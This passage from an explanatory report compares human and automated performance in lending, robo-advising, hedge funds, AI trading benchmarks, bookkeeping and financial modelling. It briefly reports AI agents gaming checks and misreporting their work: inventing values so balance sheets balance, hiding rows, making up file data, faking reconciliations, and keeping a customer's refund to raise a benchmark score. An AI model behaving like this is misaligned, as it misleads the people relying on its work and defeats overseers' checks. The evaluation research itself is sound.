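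Khoei also compared lenders that relied entirely on software with lenders that used both methods, in a sample of 4.45 million loans. Defaults within 36 months rose by 2.6 percentage points at the automated lenders relative to the mixed ones. This estimate is more believable, but it has a similar weakness. Before the pandemic, 8.3% of loans at the mixed lenders defaulted within 36 months, compared with 2.2% at the automated ones. If both rates had halved, the mixed lenders' rate would have fallen by about three points more, making the automated lenders appear to have got worse. Khoei compares borrowers with similar incomes and credit scores, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

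The proposed explanation is still plausible. Government support and payment holidays had temporarily raised credit scores, and a model trained on earlier data would not adjust for this. An underwriter could give the higher scores less weight, or worry about a borrower who worked in a restaurant. Khoei finds that after the pandemic began, underwriters made smaller loans relative to the value of the car than the software did, but the data do not record their reasons. Lenders also needed months of repayment data before they could refit their models, and Khoei adds that fair-lending oversight can slow such changes. The gap narrowed in later years, which is consistent with the models having been updated.

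Like other lending studies, this one includes only approved loans. If underwriters became much stricter in 2020, the borrowers they approved would default less often, but the data would not show how many good applicants they turned away.

The results also changed a lot between drafts. The July 2025 version of *When Models Fail* used 13,924 loans made up to September 2020 and estimated a change of 6.3 points. It claimed that software had been better before the pandemic, although the difference was not statistically significant. It also found little change in loan terms and took this as a sign that the software had failed to adapt. The September version found that loan terms did change, and Khoei reads this as evidence that people adapted. The paper gives some reason to suspect that automated lending did worse when conditions changed, but it does not reliably show by how much.

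*Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) studies a platform where online lenders used statistical models to make offers to small businesses in March 2020. At their peak, applications were more than double their earlier level, and the applicants' credit quality had improved. In the second half of the month, the number of offers fell to less than a tenth of its peak, and many lenders left the platform.

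The offers lenders still made hardly reflected how exposed a business was to the pandemic, and there was no sign that lenders had moved towards applicants with higher credit scores. The economists conclude that lenders kept using their old models until they realised the models no longer worked, and then stopped lending. On this account, people intervened only by switching the software off, which avoided bad loans but also denied sound businesses credit when they most needed it.

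*Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2022), an earlier version of the study, puts more weight on another explanation, the lenders' funding. A lender that has run out of money must stop lending however good its model is. Both explanations may be true, since investors who distrust a lender's model have good reason to stop funding it. Banks continued to lend, which Ben-David and colleagues attribute to the banks' use of soft information and existing relationships. But banks also have deposits to lend from, so their record doesn't isolate the effect of human judgement. The study also doesn't compare how the loans performed, so it doesn't show whether people would have made fewer errors on the same applications.

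### Whether some groups bear more of the errors

A lender can have a low overall error rate even if most of its errors harm one group. Suppose two groups each contain 100 applicants, of whom 90 would repay and 10 would default. In group A, the lender's model refuses eight applicants who would default and five who would repay. The model has less information about group B, perhaps because these applicants have short credit histories. It again refuses eight who would default, but also 15 who would repay.

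The model rejects about 6% of the good borrowers in group A and 17% of those in group B. A researcher who saw only the approved loans would miss this difference, because the default rates are almost the same. The lender makes 87 loans to group A and 77 to group B, and two loans in each group default, which gives rates of 2.3% and 2.6%.

In the car-loan experiment, Jansen and colleagues tested whether the software's profit advantage varied with the share of Black, Asian or Hispanic workers in the area around the dealership, and found no significant differences. This suggests that the software was not gaining its extra profit mainly in areas with large minority populations. But this test also cannot show whether the software refused creditworthy minority applicants more often than the underwriters did, because it measures the lender's profit, uses the dealership's location instead of the borrower's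 race, and leaves out everyone who did not get a loan.

Other research on discrimination in lending has mixed results. Khoei cites Howell and co-authors for the finding that automation reduces discrimination in credit decisions, and Jansen and colleagues cite Bartlett and co-authors for a similar result about algorithmic lenders. Indarte, however, cites Fuster and co-authors, who found that algorithmic lending can make racial disparities worse. These findings may be compatible, because software can remove a loan officer's prejudice and still predict less accurately for people about whom it has less data. The results also depend on what the software replaced and whether the researcher measured approvals, interest rates or the accuracy of predictions.

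Changed conditions may also affect some borrowers more than others. In Khoei's comparison of lenders, the relative rise in defaults within 12 months at fully automated lenders was 2.6 points larger for borrowers with below-median credit scores than for the rest, and 0.8 points larger for those with below-median incomes. These lenders also raised interest rates by an extra 1 point for the low-score group and 0.5 points for the low-income group. The general fall in defaults could have distorted these default figures too. If they are roughly right, though, people with low scores were more likely to get loans they could not repay, and those who did repay helped cover the losses through higher interest.

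## Investment records of automated and human portfolios

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but an investor gets no such clear answer because a stock can rise or fall for reasons nobody could have foreseen. In both fields, a sound decision can lose money and a reckless one can make money. Averaging over many decisions helps less in investing, because stocks tend to rise and fall together. A fund that owns 200 stocks therefore has far fewer than 200 independent results.

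Some mistakes show up in the trading records themselves, whatever the return turns out to be. One is holding too few stocks. If each stock has a yearly volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) of 40%, and any two have a correlation of 0.3, then a portfolio split equally among *n* stocks has a volatility of

40% × √(0.3 + 0.7/*n*).

Portfolio volatility is 40% with one stock, about 27% with five, 24% with ten and 23% with twenty. If all the stocks have the same expected return, an investor who holds only one takes much more risk without expecting a higher return.

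Another bias is the *disposition effect*, the tendency to sell winners and keep losers. Say an investor has ten stocks that have risen since she bought them and ten that have fallen, and she sells four of the winners and one of the losers. The price she paid doesn't affect what a stock will earn from now on. She may have a good reason for any one of these sales, but the same pattern over hundreds of sales suggests a mistake.

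### A robo-adviser at an Indian brokerage

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, studied both mistakes among clients of an Indian brokerage that offered a robo-adviser. This program used past prices to calculate which mix of stocks gave the best trade-off between expected return and volatility. It could rebalance a client's holdings and add up to 15 stocks from the brokerage's list, but the client had to approve the trades by clicking a button that made them all.

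Clients who adopted the tool already had more money invested and better risk-adjusted returns than those who did not, so comparing the two groups would have overstated its benefits. The economists instead compared each client's record before and after adoption. They also looked at days when the brokerage's staff phoned clients to promote the tool, and compared clients who used it during the call with those who didn't pick up. This second comparison confirmed the results, but it was not equivalent to random assignment, because clients who answered and declined the tool are not in the treated group, and those who accepted may have been ready to change their habits anyway.

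The clients who gained had held fewer than five stocks. They diversified, their volatility fell and their returns improved relative to the market. Clients who had held more than ten stocks barely diversified further. They traded more, but their average returns did not improve. This is probably because, as the formula above shows, most of the benefit of diversification comes from the first few stocks.

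Among all clients, the disposition effect, trend chasing and the rank effect all weakened, but none disappeared. Trend chasing is buying stocks that have just gone up, and the rank effect is a tendency to trade the best and worst performers in one's portfolio and ignore those in the middle. D'Acunto and colleagues point out that part of the improvement could be mechanical, because the tool's own recommendations should be free of these biases. The comparison is with clients investing for themselves, so it can't show whether the software beats a professional.

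### Hedge funds run by rules and by people

*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared two types of hedge fund, using data on more than 9,000 funds from 1996 to 2014. In *systematic* funds, a computer applies trading rules with little or no daily human intervention, while in *discretionary* funds, people make the decisions. The study classified a fund as systematic if its description contained words such as "algorithm" or "model", so it must have misclassified some funds.

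They subtracted from each group's returns whatever an investor could have earned from well-known sources, such as the stock market as a whole. These are the yearly averages after fees, where "macro" funds bet on broad movements in markets such as bonds and currencies:

| | Risk-adjusted return | Volatility | Return divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic macro | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
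| Discretionary macro | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Systematic equity | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Discretionary equity | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic funds have slightly higher ratios in the last column. But over eighteen and a half years, such a ratio has a standard error of about 0.23, so either gap could be due to chance. Harvey and colleagues also conclude that performance was similar.

The macro figures depend a lot on the adjustments. Crediting funds for the protection they offer in turbulent markets added 3.2 percentage points a year to the figure for systematic macro funds and 1.3 to the figure for discretionary ones. The researchers did not subtract the returns to trend following in futures markets, because trend following was not well documented in 1996. Many systematic macro funds follow trends, so subtracting those returns would probably have reduced their 4.9% figure. All four researchers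 had worked for or advised Man Group, a firm that sells systematic funds.

Harvey and colleagues dealt with *survivorship*, a common source of error in fund records. Suppose 100 funds return 3% on average, and the worst 20, which averaged −12%, close down. A database of the remaining 80 would show an average return of 6.75%. To avoid this error, they included closed funds. They also left out returns from before a fund joined the database, because a fund can wait to join until it has a good record.

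The robo-adviser and the systematic funds both ran on earlier rule-based and statistical methods, not on AI agents.

### How many months it takes to rule out luck

If a portfolio's true average advantage over its benchmark is 2 percentage points a year, the time needed to detect it depends on how much the gap between their returns varies. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that estimates of an AI agent's advantage from a year of daily returns typically had a standard error of about 7.2 points. If months are independent, that corresponds to 7.2/√12 ≈ 2.08 points of noise in a single month, compared with an average monthly advantage of 2/12 ≈ 0.167 points.

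By the usual standard, the average gap must be about twice its standard error. For *n* months, this means

0.167 ≥ 2 × 2.08/√*n*, or *n* ≥ (2 × 2.08/0.167)² ≈ 620.

That is nearly 52 years. Even then, a portfolio with a true advantage of 2 points would pass the test only about half the time, because bad luck is as likely as good luck. An 80% chance of passing would take about a century. Here is the same calculation for other cases:

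| True advantage per year | Months needed if yearly noise is 3 points | Months needed if yearly noise is 7.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 432 | 2,488 |
| 2 points | 108 | 622 |
| 5 points | 17 | 100 |
| 10 points | 4 | 25 |

It takes just as long to show that a portfolio is 2 points worse than its benchmark. Out of 100 funds with no skill, two or three would appear to beat the market by this standard.

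### Trading tests of AI agents

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 language models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade 20 large American stocks, using recorded data from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks and holding them returned 0.4%, and the largest fall from a peak was 15.2%. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2, returned between −2.8% and 2.5%, and their largest falls were between 11.2% and 14.9%.

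Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that most models struggled to beat buying and holding, but eight of the 13 models in their results table had a higher return. These models led by at most 2.1 percentage points, and the test did not include trading costs. Kimi K2 led by an average of 1.5 points over three runs on the same market data, but its returns had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs. Results also depended on the months tested. They report that every agent trailed buying and holding in a falling market from January to April 2025 and beat it in a rising market from May to August.

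*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in live markets: GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-Max and MiniMax-M2. The agents traded without human intervention and had to find their own news.

| | US stocks | Chinese stocks | Cryptocurrencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2025 | 1 Oct–7 Nov | 1 Oct–7 Nov | 1–14 Nov |
| Benchmark's return | 1.9% | 1.7% | −14.3% |
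| Agents' returns | −0.1% to 9.6% | −3.9% to 1.3% | −18.6% to −12.2% |
| Agents that beat the benchmark | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Benchmark's largest fall | 3.9% | 2.0% | 15.7% |
| Agents' largest falls | 4.9% to 10.6% | 2.2% to 5.9% | 14.0% to 20.2% |

MiniMax-M2 returned 9.6% on US stocks with a yearly volatility of about 25%, compared with 17% for the benchmark. If the two had a correlation of 0.7, chance alone would typically separate their returns by nearly 6 points over five weeks, so MiniMax-M2's lead of 7.7 points is not very unusual. Among six agents with no skill and independent luck, at least one would do this well more than 40% of the time. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test, also found that success in one market did not carry over to others.

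Fan and colleagues describe two of DeepSeek's decisions. On 10 October, it read about new American tariff threats, moved money from technology into safer sectors, and avoided part of a sharp fall. They present this as sound reasoning. Later that month, it moved into safer sectors in China after reading a single news report, and missed a rise. They call this an error because the agent had not checked the report against other sources. The criticism is fair, but they might not have made it if Chinese stocks had fallen.

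Wang's newer test covers more market conditions, replaying 2020, 2022 and most of 2026 for six small and mid-size models in 91 runs. From 2 January to 11 November 2026, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, compared with 12.1% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In 2022, when SPY lost 18.6%, all six models lost less on average, but mainly because they kept so much money in cash.

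After adjusting for this and other exposures, Wang found no run with a statistically significant advantage. The standard error for a single run was 7.2 points, so the lack of significance in any one run means little. The average over all runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which suggests that these models have little or no stock-picking skill, though stronger models might do better.

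In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that their simulated account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, compared with 14.4% for SPY, an S&P 500 index fund, although the account's largest fall was also bigger than SPY's. The system combined language models with fixed rules that favoured stocks with recent gains, and the account ran with rule-based fallbacks. The language models may therefore have contributed little to the gain, and the record covers only five and a half months.

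### How a test can flatter an agent

Survivorship bias can enter through the list of stocks. Wang's agents chose among 56 companies that are large today. An equal investment in each of the 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for SPY, but nobody in 2020 knew which companies would still be large six years later.

A model's training data may also cover the test period. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5, without a search engine, correctly described how Apple's stock moved in 2021. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements (1 would be a perfect ranking). For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. Yet its forecasts did not improve when Wang showed it the companies' real names. A model can therefore remember a period without trading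 better in it, but researchers who test models on old data can't assume that memory had no effect on the results.

A test can also give the agent news too early. Companies often publish results after the market closes, and a test that matches news to prices only by date lets the agent trade on those results at that day's closing price. Wang tried a simple rule that bought a stock after good company news and bet against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade with date matching and lost 0.07% when it could trade only after publication.

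### Mistakes in the agents' decisions

Wang also reduced the market's influence on his assessment of the agents' decisions by replacing the stock in each of 9,101 purchases and sales with a random one from the same sector on the same day. An agent with no skill would on average rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions, and the agents averaged the 54th. Their timing in the 2020 crash was poor. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

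The agents were much better at following instructions than at making investment judgements. They failed to give a usable reply in only 4 of 4,394 decision steps, and all four failures came from the smallest model. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share of its portfolio in stocks fell by about 30 percentage points.

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two groups of agents in commercial use that their own company built. In one group, 3,505 accounts traded cryptocurrencies with users' real money for 21 days, and about 16% made a profit. However, each trade cost 2.3% in fees, and there is no human comparison group.

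The other group of agents traded mostly simulated money at live prices, and the researchers compared it with human traders from an exchange's leaderboard. Over four days in August 2026, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades and the people on 50%. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the human accounts made a profit. Successful traders may be overrepresented on a leaderboard, which would exaggerate the gap. But the simulation left out some trading costs that the people paid, which would shrink it.

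The agents' clearest mistake was failing to reduce *leverage*, which multiplies both gains and losses, in volatile markets. With fivefold leverage, a 20% fall wipes out the investor's stake. The agents' median leverage was five both in the calmest markets and in markets nearly six times as volatile. Users were partly responsible, because they chose a risk setting that strongly influenced leverage. Barton and colleagues found that only 205 of 6,400 positions were liquidated, or forcibly closed after heavy losses, but these accounted for 74% of gross losses. Most of the 205 came from one combination of settings, which covered about 11% of positions. The simulation liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have, so the same trades with real money would probably have led to more liquidations.

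Execution errors also occurred. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. In one 48-hour period, a technical limit on the number of automatic orders left 24 of 35 new positions without the order meant to close them if losses grew.

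## Tests of accuracy in bookkeeping and financial analysis

Bookkeeping is easier to test than investing because most of it has a right answer. If a bakery's flour invoice is for £640, the books should show £640, and anyone with the invoice can check. Researchers measured how often people make bookkeeping errors long before AI agents existed, so results from the newer tests can be compared with human error rates.

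### Errors in typing

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three ways of copying 30 paper data sheets into a computer. One group typed everything once. Another typed everything once and then compared the screen with the paper. The third used *double entry*, which means typing everything twice and letting the computer point out where the two versions disagree. (Double-entry bookkeeping is something else, a system that records each transaction in two accounts.) Preliminary figures from the experiment give the error rates:

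| Method | Average errors in 1,260 entries | Errors per entry | Time compared with single entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 12.0 | 0.95% | – |
| Visual checking | 11.1 | 0.88% | 25% longer |
| Double entry | 0.4 | 0.03% | 60% longer |

In the published results, people who checked their entries by eye made about 30 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't check at all. Fewer than 1% of entries were wrong, yet 66% of those who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common statistic calculated from the data.

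The preliminary averages leave out a few students who made especially bad mistakes. Two of them had typed whole questionnaires in the wrong order, a systematic human error, and both were in the group that compared its entries with the paper copies.

None of these students had done data entry before. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from medical studies published between 1978 and 2008 and found lower error rates, 0.29% for single entry and 0.14% for double entry. Here double entry only halves the error rate, but the two figures come mostly from different studies, so the staff and the forms may have differed too. Double entry also can't help when both typists misread the handwriting in the same way.

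The same review found an error rate of 6.57% when staff searched medical records and extracted the relevant facts. This work is probably closer to a bookkeeper's task of deciding which account an invoice belongs to. However, Garza and colleagues warn that different ways of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more, so none of these figures is a precise benchmark for software.

*Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 412 students found and corrected errors planted in 20 data sheets. Double entry was again the most accurate method. But whenever students using it left an error behind, they had made the two versions match each other without making them match the paper originals, sometimes by adding a new mistake. The researchers suggest having a different person resolve the mismatches. Later tests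 found that AI agents made the same kind of false correction.

### Errors in spreadsheets

A low error rate per entry can still leave most files with an error. *Validation and psychometric properties of the commitment to hip protectors (C-HiP) index* describes a Canadian survey of care workers in which volunteers typed each form twice. The overall error rate was 1.02%, but the two versions differed somewhere on 83.7% of the forms.

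Errors accumulate over the cells of a spreadsheet as they do over the steps of an agent's task. With an error rate of *e* per cell, and again assuming independence, the chance of at least one error in a chain of *n* cells is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Error rate per cell | 25 cells | 100 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 10% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
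| 3.9% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The bottom row uses the average from 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants, collected in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016). The 0.4% is roughly the lowest rate the paper reports from an audit of real spreadsheets. The cell count should include only formulas that somebody wrote separately. Someone who copies a formula down 1,000 rows has one main chance to get it wrong, though any mistake then appears in all 1,000.

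The formula fits the experiments fairly well. Panko's *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000) covers 1,170 spreadsheets from laboratory studies, most with only 25 to 50 cells, and 51% contained an error. For spreadsheets of that size, the formula gives between 40% and 64% at an error rate of 2% per cell.

The share of spreadsheets in real use found to contain errors depends a lot on what the auditor counts. Panko's later review reports errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets that inspectors examined intensively. An older audit of 273 spreadsheets found errors in 11%, but it counted only those large enough to increase a tax bill. Its methods probably also missed many errors, so the difference in definition does not explain the whole gap.

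Many spreadsheet errors do no damage. According to *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016), Powell, Baker and Lawson found errors in 14 of 25 spreadsheets that organisations were using. The spreadsheets' developers confirmed 117 errors, 47 of which had no effect on the numbers. The largest of the other 70 changed a result by $100 million. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) lists one workbook with six confirmed errors and a maximum effect of $32.1 million.

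In one experiment that Panko describes, 45% of spreadsheet errors were in the logic of the formulas, 31% were omissions, and 23% were mechanical slips such as mistyping a number or pointing to the wrong cell. Omissions are the hardest to find, because nothing on the screen shows that a cost was forgotten.

People also underestimate the likelihood of errors in their own spreadsheets. In another experiment, the median participant estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of participants had made one. Researchers gave the same task to undergraduates, inexperienced business students and business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development experience, and found no statistically significant differences in their error rates, although the experienced group was small.

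Careful inspection reduces spreadsheet errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) reports an experiment in which people working alone found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three found 83%. In a spreadsheet with 100 separately written formulas, each with a 3.9% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 98%. If every error were equally easy to find and inspectors corrected each one they found, a single inspector would reduce that chance to 77% and a team of three would reduce it to 49%. The real improvement may be smaller, since the errors that inspectors miss are often hard to see. Checking whether the totals look reasonable takes much less effort, but Panko found no evidence that it substantially reduces errors.

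The human standard for this work is not very high, so a company that replaces an analyst's spreadsheet with software should not assume the spreadsheet was correct.

### Financial models built by people and agents

Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between AI agents and people in financial analysis, in *FrontierFinance*. They wrote 25 tasks that require building a *financial model*, a linked spreadsheet that predicts a company's results and calculates, for example, what the company is worth or whether it can repay its debts. (These are not the language models that run the agents.) One task is to analyze a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts at $210 a share. The analyst must take past results from official filings, forecast five years of earnings, work out how the debt gets repaid, calculate the investors' return and write a presentation for the investment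 committee.

Finance professionals with two to five years' experience completed ten of the tasks. Graders marked their work and that of two agents, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, against a detailed marking scheme:

| | People | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Lowest and highest score | 67.6%–88.6% | 49.2%–80.6% | 35.3%–76.1% |
| Tasks with a higher score than the person | – | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
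| Models that needed rebuilding from scratch | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Average time | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |

Ten tasks are too few to establish that people did better than GPT-5.4. It scored 6.3 points lower on average, but the gap varied so much between tasks that its standard error is about 3.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 scored 15.4 points lower, with a standard error of about 4.7, and that gap is much harder to attribute to chance. Having to rebuild two financial models out of ten is also practically the same as having to rebuild one, but having to rebuild six is much worse.

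The conditions were not entirely equal. The professionals were unpaid volunteers, and the researchers asked them not to use their usual plug-ins. A finance expert graded the professionals' models, while trained annotators supervised by an analyst graded the agents' models. The annotators' scores closely matched the lead expert's, so the difference in graders probably had little effect on the ranking.

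The people and the agents tended to make different mistakes. The people's spreadsheets generally worked, and their errors were mostly ones of judgement. Some made crude forecasts, such as keeping a cost at the same percentage of sales although that percentage had been changing for years. The agents were good at extracting information from documents and explaining the business, but they linked forecasts to the wrong years, combined unrelated quantities in one formula and typed in fixed numbers instead of formulas. A spreadsheet full of fixed numbers can look finished but be useless, because the results don't update when the user changes an assumption.

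Some of the agents' errors were also difficult to find. One agent built about 88 hidden rows in white text to show how the result varied with different assumptions, instead of using a standard spreadsheet function. In several cases, agents made a balance sheet balance by inserting implausible, invented values. A balance sheet should balance because the entries are right, so forcing it to balance removes one of the few signs of an error. The students who made their two sets of entries match had done much the same.

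The agents' speed could still make them worth using. The graders needed about 2.5 hours for each model. Suppose a firm checks every model for that long, recognises all the failures and has a person rebuild them in 18.3 hours each. The average time per model would be:

- GPT-5.4: 0.97 + 2.5 + 0.2 × 18.3 ≈ 7.1 hours
- Opus 4.6: 0.71 + 2.5 + 0.6 × 18.3 ≈ 14.2 hours
- People: 18.3 + 2.5 + 0.1 × 18.3 ≈ 22.6 hours

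These figures leave out the time needed to repair the other models, which may be longer for the agents. They also hold only if nobody approves a bad model, and hidden rows and invented balances make that mistake more likely. Still, agents that are less accurate than people can produce a saving as long as their work is quick to check and repair.

Krumdick and colleagues also had another language model, Sonnet 4.6, grade all 25 tasks. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Opus 4.6 83.0%. On the tasks that people had also graded, it consistently scored the agents too high. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with the human grades when it graded without the detailed marking scheme, and about 0.62 with the scheme. Comparing the automatic 87.5% with the human professionals' 77.2% would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that GPT-5.4 outperformed them.

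All the agents in this test now have successors, which may do much better. Experts would need to grade agents against people again to confirm this, because the automatic scores are too inflated to be reliable evidence.

### Office tasks in wealth management

Agents can fail at simple office work as well as at hard tasks such as building a financial model. In a University of Edinburgh dissertation, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) gave an agent 12 tasks that a wealth manager's assistant might do, such as adding up a client's assets or preparing a summary for a tax return. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards. It had to find files in a simulated office system, do the calculation and then upload a document or message a colleague. Milsom divided each task into checkpoints and counted it as complete only if the agent passed them all.

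Each task had a short version, which described the desired result, and a detailed version, which also specified things like the source files, the required columns and where to save the document.

| | Short instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Checkpoints passed | 24 of 49 | 34 of 49 |
| Average number of steps | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Most of the agent's failures were in opening files or delivering results, and few were in arithmetic. When asked to total a client's assets, it passed one of five checkpoints with short instructions, because it never opened the three files that listed the assets. With detailed instructions, it passed all five. Detailed instructions did not change its score on tasks that required it to coordinate several systems, such as setting up a meeting with a colleague, and it could still fail to send a message after doing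 the calculation.

When the agent could not open a file, it sometimes invented the data and carried on. For a real client, this would be worse than a failed login that produced no report, because a neat report based on an invented account balance may reach the client without anyone noticing the error. The agent also made reasoning errors, such as misapplying tax bands, which better access to files would not have prevented.

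The test has no human comparison, and Milsom used artificial data that another language model had helped to write. The test is better evidence of where an agent can fail than of how often current agents fail.

### Errors that carry forward

The tasks so far end when the agent submits its work. In real bookkeeping, one month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so a mistake can stay in the accounts and affect later decisions.

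In an invented example, a bakery sells £1,000 of bread by card each month. The card company keeps a £30 fee and pays £970 into the bakery's bank account. An agent reads the card company's report and correctly records £1,000 of sales and £1,000 that the card company owes the bakery. When the £970 arrives, the agent should record that the card company has paid and that the £30 was a fee. Instead, it records the £970 as new sales.

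The bank balance in the books still matches the bank statement, so the most common check doesn't reveal the mistake. The agent repeats it every month. At the end of the year, the books show £23,640 of sales instead of £12,000, and a debt of £12,000 that the card company has already paid. Profit from these sales is £12,000 too high.

Now the agent notices that the card company's records show no such debt. To make the two agree, it writes off the £12,000 as money that customers failed to pay. This brings the profit down to £11,640, which happens to be exactly right:

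£23,640 − £12,000 = £12,000 − £360 = £11,640.

The bank balance, debts and profit are now correct, but the accounts still show almost twice the bakery's real sales and £12,000 of losses from customers who paid. A lender reading them might turn down a sound business, and the baker could report the wrong sales for tax. One wrong entry in January was easy to fix, but by December somebody has to correct twelve payments and a false write-off.

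Penrose's *AccountingBench* (2025) had agents close a real company's books month by month for a year and compared their balances with a professional accountant's. The best models' balances stayed close to the accountant's in the first months but diverged as errors built up. Some other models gave up before closing a single month. Some agents also used unrelated transactions to make accounts reconcile. The test covered only one company, and Penrose sells accounting software, so it may benefit if general-purpose models look inadequate. But the false reconciliations closely resemble the invented balances that Krumdick and colleagues found.

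*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, tested agents on running a simulated vending machine. Each agent began with $500, ordered stock, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but its worst run ended with less money than it had started with. In one failed run, the agent wrongly assumed that an order had arrived and tried to stock the machine with it. This was a trivial mistake that checking the stock list would have corrected, but the agent then decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

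Later models made much more money in a new version of the test. But Andon Labs reported in 2026 that one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. An agent's score is based on its final balance, so withholding a refund improves the score.

Anthropic and Andon Labs followed simulated tests with a real one in *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts when customers asked, and for a time told people to pay into an account that did not exist. The wrong account was an execution error that could have affected every customer who followed the instruction.

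In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the business with better tools, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting a price to a customer. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, which helped less. When the shopkeeping agent asked to treat a customer leniently, the manager agreed about eight times as often as it refused. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, some of whom enjoyed trying to trick the agent, and no person ran a similar shop for comparison. An ordinary shop might face fewer tricks, but some customers would probably still try to trick an agent that controls money.

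### What a test score leaves out

A score of 70.9% in *FrontierFinance* does not mean that 29.1% of the numbers were wrong. It is a share of the available marks, and the marking scheme deducted more for mistakes that would take longer to fix. Time to fix can be very different from harm. Suppose a company should produce £100 million of cash next year, growing by 2% a year forever. At a discount rate of 8%, its value is

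£100 million / (0.08 − 0.02) ≈ £1,667 million.

At a discount rate of 9%, the company is worth £1,429 million. An analyst can correct the wrong rate in a few seconds, but a buyer who relies on it misjudges the value by £238 million.

To estimate the rate of harmful errors in actual use, a firm would need to know how often each kind of task comes up, how many mistakes its checks catch and what the remaining ones cost. A benchmark usually fixes the mix of tasks and involves no customers who could lose money. Scores also depend on the test's design. Milsom's agent passed 15% of the checkpoints on an older set of finance tasks and 49% on the new set with short instructions. Milsom attributes the rise to better grading, but the new tasks were also different and some files were easier to reach, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

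Most of these tests also don't measure whether an agent stops to ask questions when it should. *FrontierFinance* instructed agents never to ask questions or wait for a reply, and to note any problems or missing data in a separate file. An agent that found two conflicting figures therefore had to choose one, whereas a junior analyst could have asked a colleague.

Suppose two agents each process 1,000 invoices of £640 each, 20 of which are fraudulent. The first agent pays them all, while the second pays 960 genuine invoices and sends the other 40, including all 20 fraudulent ones, to a person. A test that gives credit only for correct payments would score the first agent at 98% and the second at 96%, even though the first paid £12,800 to fraudsters and the second only left someone with 40 phone calls to make.

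## Accident reports from trading and payments

The tests in the previous section ended when an agent handed in its work. In practice, an instruction may pass through several programs and people before any money moves, and mistakes can happen at any step. Regulators and courts have reconstructed a few of the resulting accidents almost minute by minute. The main programs involved followed fixed rules, so these accidents provide little evidence about statistical models or AI agents.

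### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the firm's accident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so they were never tested at trial.

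One of Knight's programs, SMARS, split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten orders for 100 shares each. Such a program has to count the shares it has bought so that it stops at 1,000.

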